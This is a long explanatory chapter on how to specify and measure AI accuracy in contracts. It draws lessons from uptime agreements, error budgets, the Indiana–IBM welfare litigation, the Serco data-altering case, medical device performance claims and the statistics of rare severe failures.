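One 43-minute outage uses up the same downtime allowance as 43 one-minute outages. Hauer and colleagues compare ten seconds of failure at the start of every hour with one six-hour outage a quarter. Both add up to six hours over 90 days, and none of the existing measures could distinguish them. But users can get past a ten-second failure by trying again, while a six-hour outage takes up most of their working day.

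A shorter measurement window can reveal a long outage that a longer window hides. *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) gives an uptime target of 99.5% for customers who reserve capacity. Over 30 days, that allows 216 minutes of failure. The six-hour outage would breach the target, but the ten-second failures, which add up to 120 minutes a month, would not. Over a quarter, the allowance is 648 minutes, and neither pattern would breach the target. Hauer and colleagues recommend calculating availability over windows of many lengths at once. They also weight users equally, because Google's most active users send about 1,000 times as many requests as its least active ones and would otherwise dominate the result.

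AI errors can bunch in the same way. Suppose the insurer's system normally gets 1% of summaries wrong, but on one bad day it gets 30% wrong. That day produces about 100 false summaries and the rest of the month about 97, so the monthly rate is 1.97%, just within the 2% limit. If the insurer spreads its sample over the month, at 17 summaries a day, it can flag any day with three or more errors. This check would catch the bad day about 92% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 2% of ordinary months. It requires almost no extra grading, but somebody has to grade the summaries within a day or two for the warning to be much use.

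Engineers often measure response times with percentiles instead of averages. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of requests finish. In an example from Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% take about a second. The average is about 98 milliseconds, which would meet a 100-millisecond target despite the slow requests. Google suggests setting several limits, for example that 90% of requests finish within 1 millisecond, 99% within 10 and 99.9% within 100.

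Percentile targets are useful only when errors vary in size. Under the insurer's definition, a summary is either right or wrong, so percentiles don't help there, but they would if the system also estimated repair costs. Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 estimates are wrong by $20 and 200 are wrong by $2,000. The average error is just under $60, but the system would fail a target requiring 99% of estimates to be within $500 of the final bill. The insurer could check every estimate because it eventually receives every bill. Percentile targets limit how many large errors there are, but not how large the worst ones can be. Even with a second limit covering 99.9% of estimates, ten a month could be wrong by any amount.

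### Error budgets

In site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping its services running, teams treat the failures they allow as a budget. This *error budget* is 100% minus the reliability target. For a 99.9% target, Google Cloud (2017) gives a monthly budget of 43.2 minutes of downtime. Teams can also count failed requests. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, Thurgood (2018) describes an online game that receives a million requests in four weeks and has a budget of 1,000 failures.

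If the game fails more than that in the preceding four weeks, the team stops releasing changes, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and take at least one top-priority action to deal with the cause.

The budget settles a recurring argument between developers and the engineers who run the service. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, developers want to release features quickly, while the engineers running the service prefer fewer changes. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. With a shared budget, developers can take risks while plenty is left and have a reason to test more carefully as it runs out.

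Thurgood's policy states that it is not a punishment. A service credit moves money to the buyer but lets the vendor carry on as before, and the vendor may come to treat it as a price. A spent error budget changes what the engineers do next. AWS excludes outages with outside causes from its calculation, whereas at Google a network failure still uses up the budget. If the whole company's network was at fault, however, the team may keep working on new features instead of reliability.

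If developers keep writing code while releases are stopped, they build up a backlog of changes, and Google Cloud (2018) warns that a series of broken releases is then almost inevitable. Teams may also use their judgment about whether to stop releases. In one Google Cloud example, a single outage uses 70% of a 30-day budget and background errors take the service over its limit. Releases can still continue if the engineers consider that kind of fault rare or adequately fixed. In Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles disagreements. A buyer and a vendor have no common boss, so their contract would have to list the exceptions.

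A 2% limit on the insurer's 10,000 monthly summaries gives the vendor an error budget of 200 false summaries a month. Once the vendor has used that up, the contract could bar it from changing the insurer's version except to fix errors. A vendor with many customers can't stop all development for one of them, but it can leave that customer on a pinned version.

However, the insurer doesn't know exactly how much of the budget is left. Seven errors in a sample of 500 suggest about 140 in the month, but the true number could plausibly be from 60 to 290. The acceptance rule should therefore decide when the freeze starts. A freeze also doesn't help with errors that weren't caused by a change to the system. For example, if a large garage starts using a new form, the vendor has to change the system to read it.

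### Indiana's welfare contract

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise the system that decides who qualifies for welfare. People would apply online or through call centres instead of meeting a caseworker. In October 2009, after IBM's system had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties, the state announced it was cancelling the contract over repeated failures of quality and timeliness. Indiana and IBM sued each other.

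The trial judge, David Dreyer, ruled in 2012 that IBM had not materially breached the contract. The Indiana Lawyer's *State must pay $52M over terminated welfare contract* quotes his view that "Neither party deserves to win this case". The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) sets out his reasoning. The state had received substantial benefits, including a paperless system, less fraud and lower administrative costs. IBM had consistently missed some timeliness targets, but it had paid the damages the contract set for missing them, and Dreyer treated those payments as an alternative to performance. He also considered a recession, floods and unexpectedly high demand for a new state health insurance plan.

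An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2014. The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court* reports that, in the court's view, "the heart of this contract was to provide services to the poor" in line with federal law, and IBM had failed to do that.

The state supreme court also found a material breach, but for a different reason. The contract defined a breach as material if it was "material considering this Agreement as a whole", and listed eight standards for judging IBM's performance. The court held that these terms governed, so the judge should not have weighed IBM's failures against the benefits to the state. One standard was the state's satisfaction, and IBM executives had admitted that the state had good reason to be dissatisfied. IBM's failures were serious enough to be a material breach only when taken together.

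The court thought the appeals judges might have relied too heavily on the contract's stated purpose, because another clause prevented the policy objectives from adding to IBM's obligations. The objectives still counted because one of the eight standards was IBM's efforts to help the state achieve them. The damages IBM had paid didn't excuse IBM, since the contract expressly preserved the state's right to cancel. The contract also had procedures for requesting changes and giving notice, which IBM hadn't used for the recession or the floods. IBM had already received extra fees for the health plan.

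The Indiana Supreme Court (2019) upheld an award to the state of $125 million in direct damages. A 2016 ruling had left IBM entitled to about $49.5 million for subcontracts and equipment.

The contract set detailed accuracy targets and measured errors more strictly than the state had before. But the targets applied only once the new system was running in every county, so they never took effect in a project that cost the state $437 million. A buyer that introduces an AI system in stages needs targets for the pilot as well as the finished system.

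### Altered figures in Cornwall

The outsourcing company Serco provided urgent care from family doctors in Cornwall, England, when surgeries were closed. It reported its own response times to the primary care trust, the local health body that paid it. Whistleblowers complained that staff were altering the figures, so the trust had its auditors compare 80 reported cases with the raw data. The auditors concluded that the reports were accurate.

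Serco then checked all 107,000 interactions from January to June 2012. The National Audit Office's *Memorandum on the provision of the out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall* (2013) reports that Serco found 252 changes that were inappropriate or had no evidence to justify them. These changes affected only 0.2% of the interactions, but they made performance look better than it was on seven of 152 reported measures. Some measures covered very few patients. In January 2012, only ten patients needed an emergency appointment within an hour, so one late appointment would lower the result from 100% to 90%.

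The auditors' method was unlikely to detect the changes staff had made. Staff made 52 of them in the raw data itself, so a comparison with the raw data would not have revealed them. The other 200 were in the spreadsheets used for reporting, and a random sample of 80 interactions had only about a 14% chance of including any of them.

In the spreadsheets, staff most often blamed missed targets on delays caused by the patient. Such a delay was a legitimate exclusion if, for example, the doctor arrived and nobody was home. An auditor who suspects gaming should therefore start with the exclusions. In Cornwall, that would have meant checking every case marked as the patient's fault against the drivers' logs and recorded calls, the kind of evidence Serco's own investigators used. Inspectors had also noticed that a manager, much like the SNAP committees, rechecked calls recorded as failures but not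 those recorded as successes.

The altered figures did not affect Serco's pay. The two employees who changed them gave no reason and gained nothing financially, so keeping pay separate from a measure doesn't guarantee honest reporting. Serco later offered to repay £85,000 in bonuses for its work in 2012, according to the BBC's *Serco out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall had 'bullying culture'*. More usefully, the trust began receiving unaltered data, and a joint working group with direct access to Serco's system met every two weeks to check it.

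### Adapting these clauses for wrong answers

Measurement windows can be applied to AI errors with little change, but exclusions need more care. AWS's *Amazon Machine Learning Language Service Level Agreement* excludes problems that result from the customer's "inputs". This exclusion probably matters little in an uptime clause, but it could excuse almost any error in an accuracy clause, because the vendor can usually find something odd about the customer's scan or wording.

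The insurer could exclude only pages that two people can't read, and require the system to flag them before anyone grades its summaries. In *Nines are Not Enough*, Mogul and Wilkes (2019) suggest pairing what a customer can expect of a cloud service with what the provider can expect of the customer. For example, the insurer might promise that no more than 10% of claims will be handwritten. If the share exceeds that, the vendor should have to request an adjustment at the time, as IBM should have done, rather than after missing the target.

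Credits should not be the only remedy. At a February 2026 roundtable held by the law firm Loeb, lawyers said that service levels for accuracy were worth negotiating but that credits were often not enough. A contract could also require the vendor to retrain the model and correct the faulty output. Given the Indiana case, the contract should also state that paying a credit does not excuse the failure or limit the customer's right to cancel.

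The insurer should also state in the contract what the system is for, such as giving staff summaries they can rely on without reopening the file. The contract must make that purpose one of the standards for judging the vendor, or a court may treat it as background. A vendor can fairly object that a statement of purpose is too vague to determine monthly fees. It is better suited to deciding whether a series of failures justifies cancellation.

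Service-level agreements assume that the customer will know when the service has failed, and this assumption doesn't carry over to AI contracts. In an outage, requests stop working and the server can count the failures automatically. But a false summary looks much like a true one, and a person needs ten minutes with the claim file to find it.

Even an AI developer can be slow to notice that its product has got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that harmed its programming tool. Users began complaining in early March, but the company at first struggled to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. One change contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The change passed several code reviews and automated tests, and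 Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The company had fixed all three problems by 20 April. The Decoder reported that an earlier drop in quality, in August and September 2025, also went unnoticed inside the company for too long. Under a clause like AWS's, a poor answer in either period would have counted as a successful request. The insurer's staff can't test a summary the way programmers can test code by running it.

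This makes the usual claim procedure unworkable for accuracy. Under AWS's deadline, a customer has until the end of May to claim for a failure in March. An insurer that learns in September that it paid a fraudulent claim in March has missed that deadline. For errors like these, the deadline should run from the day the insurer discovers them, perhaps with a final cut-off after 18 months so that the vendor can close its accounts. AWS also requires customers to list every failed interval. An insurer can't list every error because it will never find them all, so a random sample should be enough to prove that the vendor missed the target.

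## What do medical device performance claims teach?

A person with diabetes can't tell whether a glucose reading is wrong by looking at it, just as the insurer's staff can't spot a false summary without opening the file. Regulators require companies that make devices like this to compare them with a more trustworthy method and show the results before selling them, rather than relying on users to notice failures.

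The resulting performance claim covers only one *intended use*, such as detecting one disease in one kind of patient. It specifies the *reference standard*, which is the method used to determine the right answers, and a threshold that the company can't change once the results are in. The AI contract templates leave most of these details blank.

### A trial with its terms fixed in advance

Diabetes can damage the retina. Treatment for this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, works best when doctors find it early. IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of the back of the eye and decides, without a doctor, whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. In 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in any field of medicine.

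*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI after four hours of training, because similar staff would operate it in practice. Certified photographers then took a more extensive set with another camera. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded those pictures by majority vote, without seeing the AI's answers.

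IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began, held the images and results, and did all the maintenance until the data were final. A buyer of AI could do something similar cheaply by having a third party hold the exact version being tested.

The system caught 173 of the 198 people who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After statistical adjustments, its sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The researchers had recruited extra patients with very high blood sugar to find enough cases. They corrected for the effect on the group without the disease, so the adjustment mainly changed specificity.

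The trial's plan required the results to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The better-known figures, including 85% for sensitivity, were the levels the researchers expected to find, and they chose a sample large enough to give a system that good at least an 85% chance of passing. The trial didn't show that sensitivity exceeded 85%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. To show that with the same confidence, the system would have needed to correctly identify about 179 of the 198 patients, or 90%.

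A contract that just says "85% sensitivity, as in the trial", without a failing rate, could therefore mean two quite different tests.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale, so 85% is more demanding than it may sound. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. The insurer could set its own threshold in the same way, by first measuring how many claims its clerks get wrong.

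An almost identical version of the system had scored 97% in a laboratory. The researchers think the reference standard explains part of the drop. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same photographs the AI saw, so they could not find disease outside the frame. The trial's reference photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina. Likewise, a grader who reads only the pages that reached the insurer's system won't notice if the scanner dropped one.

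### Counting the unreadable images

The headline figures exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. The Wisconsin centre had no complete grading for 40 of them, and the AI classified the images of the other 33 as too poor to assess.

The AI couldn't give up easily. Staff had up to three attempts, then widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had up to three more. The trial also reported how often the AI gave an answer, 96.1%, as a result in its own right. Even so, the sensitivity depends on what happens to the remaining 33, of whom 10 turned out to have the disease:

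| How the 33 unreadable patients count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| As referrals to an eye specialist | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
| As errors | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

The middle row is the fairest if the clinic refers everyone whose images are unreadable. If it tells them to come back next year, the bottom row is closer to the truth. The same software can therefore have a different sensitivity in two clinics because their staff handle these patients differently.

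As a worst case, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the AI had been wrong about all 40 without a reference grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, which would still have ruled out the failing rates. The same assumption is a good rule for any contract in which graders can't settle some of the cases. If the vendor still passes, the parties don't need to argue about those cases.

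The 73 patients also differed from the rest. Nearly half had clouded or ungradable lenses, compared with about a tenth of the others. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 but 28% of those with a full result. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of those two shares, chance would produce such a gap only about once in a thousand trials. A vendor that reports accuracy for specific groups should also report how often its system gives no answer for each group.

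Unreadable images remain a problem outside trials. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (January 2026) compared the system with ophthalmologists' examinations. The system did best on severe disease, with a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5% among patients with usable images. When the researchers included patients with no image or an unreadable one, every sensitivity and specificity figure fell.

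### Two limits for glucose meters

Glucose meters give a number instead of a yes or no, so their errors vary in size. People with diabetes use the number to decide whether to take insulin to lower their blood sugar or eat something sugary to raise it. The international standard for home meters, ISO 15197, limits both how often a meter may be wrong and how harmful the errors may be. *System accuracy evaluation of 18 CE-marked current-generation blood glucose monitoring systems* (Pleus, Baumstark and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard's two criteria.

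At least 95% of readings must be within 15 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) of a laboratory measurement when the true level is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% when it is 100 mg/dL or more. A true level of 80 allows readings from 65 to 95, and a true level of 200 allows 170 to 230. ISO (2013) announced that manufacturers would have to improve accuracy from within 20% to within 15%.

On its own, this criterion would allow the other 5% to be wrong by any amount. A meter could read 250 when the true level was 50, and the patient might take insulin and pass out. So at least 99% of readings must also fall in zones A and B of an *error grid*, a chart that plots readings against true levels. Experts have divided the chart into zones by what a patient would probably do with the reading. An error in zone A wouldn't change the treatment. An error in zone B might, but with little or no effect on the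 patient's health. Errors in the zones beyond B could do harm.

The size of an error does not determine its zone. A reading of 360 when the true level is 300 breaks the 15% limit, but the patient has high blood sugar either way. The same is true of the insurer's repair estimates. Suppose damage above $5,000 needs an inspection. An estimate of $4,800 for $5,300 of damage is off by only $500 but cancels the inspection, while an estimate of $9,000 for $12,000 of damage is off by $3,000 and still leads to one. A grid for these estimates would take an afternoon to draw and would probably describe the insurer's losses better than an average error in dollars.

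ISO 15197 also sets the mix of glucose levels in the test samples. Of at least 100 blood samples, 5% must be at or below 50 mg/dL, 15% between 50 and 80, and so on up to 5% above 400, so a manufacturer can't test mostly the easy levels in the middle. If too few volunteers have extreme levels, the laboratory may make samples by letting blood stand until its glucose drops, or by adding glucose. An AI buyer could similarly write artificial claims for situations that matter but are rare.

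A meter could still meet the standard's 95% criterion while missing the 15 mg/dL limit on every sample with very low glucose. Those samples make up only 5% of the total, so the meter would pass as long as its errors on them stayed within zones A and B. *ISO/CD 15197*, a record from Albania's standards body, DPS, shows that a revision of the standard was at the committee-draft stage in March 2026.

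### Separate limits for each range, and errors that may not happen

The American rules for one newer type of device close that gap. An integrated continuous glucose monitor is a sensor that people wear, and it can send its readings to an insulin pump that doses automatically. The limits in FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) differ by range:

| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Readings that are close to the laboratory value | Readings that are not badly wrong |
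|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

Each percentage applies to the lower 95% confidence bound, so a small study needs a higher observed percentage than a large one to pass. If the readings were independent, about 78 close readings out of 100 would be enough in the middle range, or about 725 out of 1,000. Readings from one person's sensor usually aren't independent, so the observed percentage has to be higher still.

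The left-hand limits protect everyday decisions about food and insulin. The right-hand limits are much stricter and guard against errors large enough to cause the wrong treatment. Across all ranges together, the bound for readings within 20% must exceed 87%, so a sensor cannot pass by barely meeting the limits in each range.

The FDA bars two kinds of error outright. When the sensor reads below 70, the true level may never be above 180, because the patient might eat sugar or the pump might withhold insulin when the patient needs more insulin. When the sensor reads above 180, the true level may never be below 70. The second error is more frightening because insulin could make someone with low blood sugar unconscious. A device fails if either error occurs even once in the clinical study, however good its average. Passing doesn't prove that these errors will never happen in use, because even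 a large study covers a tiny fraction of the readings that patients will rely on.

Trends have a separate limit. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by over 1 mg/dL a minute when it is actually falling by over 2, or the reverse. Someone at 100 mg/dL whose glucose fell by 2 a minute would be at 40 in half an hour, while the display gave no sign that they needed to eat. The first two readings could both be accurate, so a limit on individual readings wouldn't catch the error.

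The company must also show that missing readings won't stop a connected device from working as intended. It must provide evidence for children, or justify not having any, because a sensor may work less well for them.

The ranges in the table are based on the sensor's reading, not the true glucose level. This suits patients, who see only the reading, and it resembles precision. But if the true level is 60 and the sensor reads 110, the error is counted in the large middle group, where good readings can dilute it. The FDA addresses this by requiring the label to also report accuracy by true glucose level and the rate of missed alerts. The insurer likewise needs to measure sensitivity as well as precision.

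### When cleared meters went back to the laboratory

Passing a test before sale doesn't guarantee that the product in the shops is as good. Between 2013 and 2015, 18 blood glucose meters, all cleared by the FDA, made up about 90% of the systems that American patients used. Klonoff, Parkes and colleagues bought these meters from ordinary outlets for the Diabetes Technology Society and tested them on 1,035 people in three studies (*Investigation of the Accuracy of 18 Marketed Blood Glucose Monitors*, 2018). Six meters met the accuracy standard in all three studies, five in two, three in one and four in none.

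Trained professionals took the readings, so user error didn't cause the poor results. The standard was also lenient. In a study of 100 readings, a meter needed 91 within the 15 mg/dL or 15% limits, although the ISO criterion is 95%. By a simple calculation, a meter with a true rate of exactly 95% would pass all three studies about 92% of the time, while one at 90% would do so only about 9% of the time. Requiring three passes therefore made the lenient rule fairly hard for bad meters to meet while still letting most good ones pass.

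Repeating the test also exposed inconsistency. In the meter-by-meter results that Klonoff, Parkes and colleagues list on the society's website, a Walmart meter, the ReliOn Ultima, scored 96%, 97% and then 75% in three studies. Its overall score of 89% obscures the difference between them. Chance can't plausibly explain the 75%, but a bad batch of test strips or a problem at one site might.

Still, the results don't prove that manufacturers misled the FDA. Some of these meters probably reached the market under the older 20% limit. By my reading of the same tables, that would explain

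 much of the gap. Only six of the 18 meters had at least 95% of their readings within 15 mg/dL or 15%, but 13 had at least 95% within 20 mg/dL or 20%. The other five fell short even of that. The worst, the Gmate Smart, was off by more than 20% in 53 of 320 readings.

The study also offers some evidence against the need for a two-part tolerance. Klonoff and colleagues ranked the meters by several measures, including average accuracy, extreme errors and clinical risk, and got almost the same order each time. A glucose meter's average accuracy is therefore a decent but imperfect guide to how often it makes large errors. The ReliOn Ultima and the Contour Classic both had 89% of readings within the limits, but the ReliOn had 17 readings that were off by more than 20%, compared with 7 for the Contour. AI errors are probably less regular, since a system that writes text can be wrong in many unrelated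 ways.

Abbott, which makes meters, provided the programme's initial funding. One of its two products in the study passed and the other, the ReliOn Ultima, failed, so the results show no obvious sign of favouritism.

European meters did better when Pleus and colleagues tested 18 of them in late 2018, with funding from six manufacturers. Fourteen met the 95% criterion, but two of those had exactly 190 good readings out of 200, and another meter failed with 189, a difference that could easily be luck. The researchers tested one batch of strips per meter, whereas ISO 15197 requires three.

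### Epic's sepsis models

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs and kill within days. Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, sells a model that scores patients every 15 minutes and warns staff about those at risk of sepsis. The figures discussed here come from Epic's own information sheet, so they are the kind of vendor claim any AI buyer might receive.

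Epic reported an *area under the curve*, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, about 12% of whom had sepsis.

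In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh doesn't accuse Epic of miscalculating, but explains that Epic and the university defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes and dated the start of the illness to when a clinician intervened. The university used clinical criteria and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. A warning may count as a correct prediction even if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, too late to help the patient.

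The insurer could easily make the same mistake. If an investigator opens a case on Monday and the system flags the claim on Tuesday, the flag is correct but too late to be useful. The definition of a success should therefore require a flag to be correct and to arrive by a deadline.

That was the first version of the model, and outside tests of it produced AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system tunes on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed this version through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60%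 of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUC | Patients with alerts who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out | Sensitivity if those cases count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

This time Epic's claim held up. Its own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan's AUC was slightly below that range. The new version also performed better than the original at every site, but as of August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

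The last two columns concern patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the results of a routine blood count were available. Wong and colleagues excluded them on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores are erratic without that test. The exclusion is defensible, since no model could have given much warning. But a hospital that took "60% sensitivity" to mean the model would catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would find that it caught fewer, and at Michigan far fewer. The final column is a simple recalculation that counts every excluded case as a miss.

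The alert level that gave 60% sensitivity also differed, with a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If a contract fixed the level at 37 for every customer, the model would miss many more cases at Michigan than at Emory. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, and the same advice applies to buyers assessing a vendor's performance claims.

### Changes after approval, and monitoring in use

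IDx locked its software for the trial, but AI vendors usually want to keep improving theirs. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes to a device before the company makes them. The company submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company doesn't need a new application to release updates that stay within the plan and pass the agreed tests. Other changes may need a new review.

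Such a plan would suit the insurer's vendor well if it expects to retrain the system every quarter as garages bring in new forms. The plan could require each new version to match the old one on 500 claims that the vendor hasn't seen, and to do no worse on Spanish ones. The template from the Intellectual Property Owners Association forbids changes that materially degrade accuracy, but the parties could argue for months about whether a change had done so. With a plan, they agree on the test before there is a result to dispute. Plans are much less useful for changes that nobody can describe in advance, such as replacing the underlying model with an entirely new one.

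The FDA is still working out how to monitor AI devices once hospitals are using them. Its guidance on managing them throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the coming year. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. It received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

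In that consultation, the FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach but wants refinements. The idea would also work well in contracts. By that reasoning, the insurer should accept more errors in summaries that staff will check than in letters that reject a claim automatically, even if the same model writes both.

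On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. It has been looking for hospitals to help develop the method. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. A contract can easily leave out the second decision. If the insurer's fraud team finds a serious fault on a Friday evening, somebody on duty needs the authority to switch the system off, and the contract shouldn't make the insurer pay minimum fees while it is off.

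### Where the comparison breaks down

Clearance gives a company permission to sell, and the buyer isn't a party to it. If a cleared device performs badly, the hospital can't use the FDA's thresholds to claim a refund unless its own contract repeats them. Public authorities may act against false accuracy claims, as Texas did in its settlement with the hospital AI company Pieces Technologies, but this is a slow way for a buyer to recover a month's fees. Clearance also rests on a study of patients elsewhere. The insurer is better placed because it can insist on a test with its own insurance claims.

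Glucose readings can also be checked against an accurate reference, which most AI tasks lack. In the European study, the reference laboratory instruments were off by no more than about 2% on average. No instrument can measure whether a claim summary is misleading, and the insurer's graders will disagree. Copying the FDA's confidence bounds without first addressing that disagreement would produce a precise estimate of a poorly defined error rate.

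The intended use is the hardest part of a device claim to copy into an AI contract. IDx-DR is designed to answer one question about one disease. In its trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic disc cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system didn't flag 6 of them. These weren't errors, because detecting glaucoma isn't part of its intended use, but a patient who heard that the test had found nothing might not appreciate the distinction.

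A general-purpose model has no defined intended use. The insurer may buy one to summarise claims, and within a month an adjuster will be asking it whether a claimant seems dishonest. The model will answer just as fluently, even though no test has covered that question. The parties can recreate an intended use by listing the permitted tasks and setting an error tolerance for each. The vendor can then reasonably refuse responsibility for errors on any other task, and the insurer has to tell its staff which tasks are permitted.

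## How should rare but severe failures be written in?

Even when the parties have agreed an error rate for each permitted task, some errors can do far more damage than others. In a hypothetical example, two systems each handle 100,000 of the insurer's claims and get 1,000 wrong, an error rate of 1%. System A's errors each cost $10 to correct. So do 990 of System B's, but in the other ten claims it omits or invents a serious injury, and the insurer loses $50,000 each time.

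| | Errors | Error rate | Total loss | Average loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 at $10 | 1% | $10,000 | $0.10 |
| System B | 990 at $10 and 10 at $50,000 | 1% | $509,900 | $5.10 |

System B costs about 51 times as much, yet it would pass an error-rate test just as easily. Having graders rate each error's severity would rarely expose the difference, because a random sample of 500 claims has only about a 5% chance of including any of the ten. The contract therefore needs separate terms for severe failures, meaning errors that do far more harm than ordinary ones.

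### The rule of three

An obvious term would be a very low limit, such as one severe failure in 100,000 cases. To see how much evidence that takes, suppose a tester checks n independent cases and finds no severe failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. This agrees with the earlier example, in which 149 summaries without an error were enough to show an error rate below about 2%.

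| Limit on severe failures | Clean cases needed | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

The last row requires two and a half years of the insurer's claims, which would take one full-time reader roughly 28 years to review. A single severe failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 cases. Good vendors would also struggle to pass. A system that fails once in 200,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 without a failure.

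The graders also have to be accurate. If they miss a fifth of severe failures, the insurer needs 375,000 cases for the same assurance, and graders who have read thousands of summaries without finding anything probably start to miss failures.

### A claim of less than 1 per 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells AI that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) reports that the company advertised "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates of less than 0.001% and less than 1 per 100,000, which are the same rate.

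In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces, whose products at least four major Texas hospitals were using. His office alleged that the company had made false and misleading statements about the products' accuracy and safety, and its investigation concluded that the advertised figures were probably inaccurate.

Pieces paid no fine and denied breaking the law. If it advertises an accuracy metric in future, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculates it or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It must also warn customers about harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products. In a statement carried by Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces maintained that it had reported its hallucination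 rate accurately and that there was no evidence of any risk to the public. It also said it had spent several years building its own system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk, because no industry-wide system exists.

The settlement doesn't establish the true rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough to test its claim. But somebody would have had to grade about 300,000 of them correctly and find no severe hallucinations, or grade more if they found any. The figure Texas quoted also has no unit. If it is a share of statements, and each summary contains 50, "1 per 100,000" means one severe hallucination in every 2,000 summaries.

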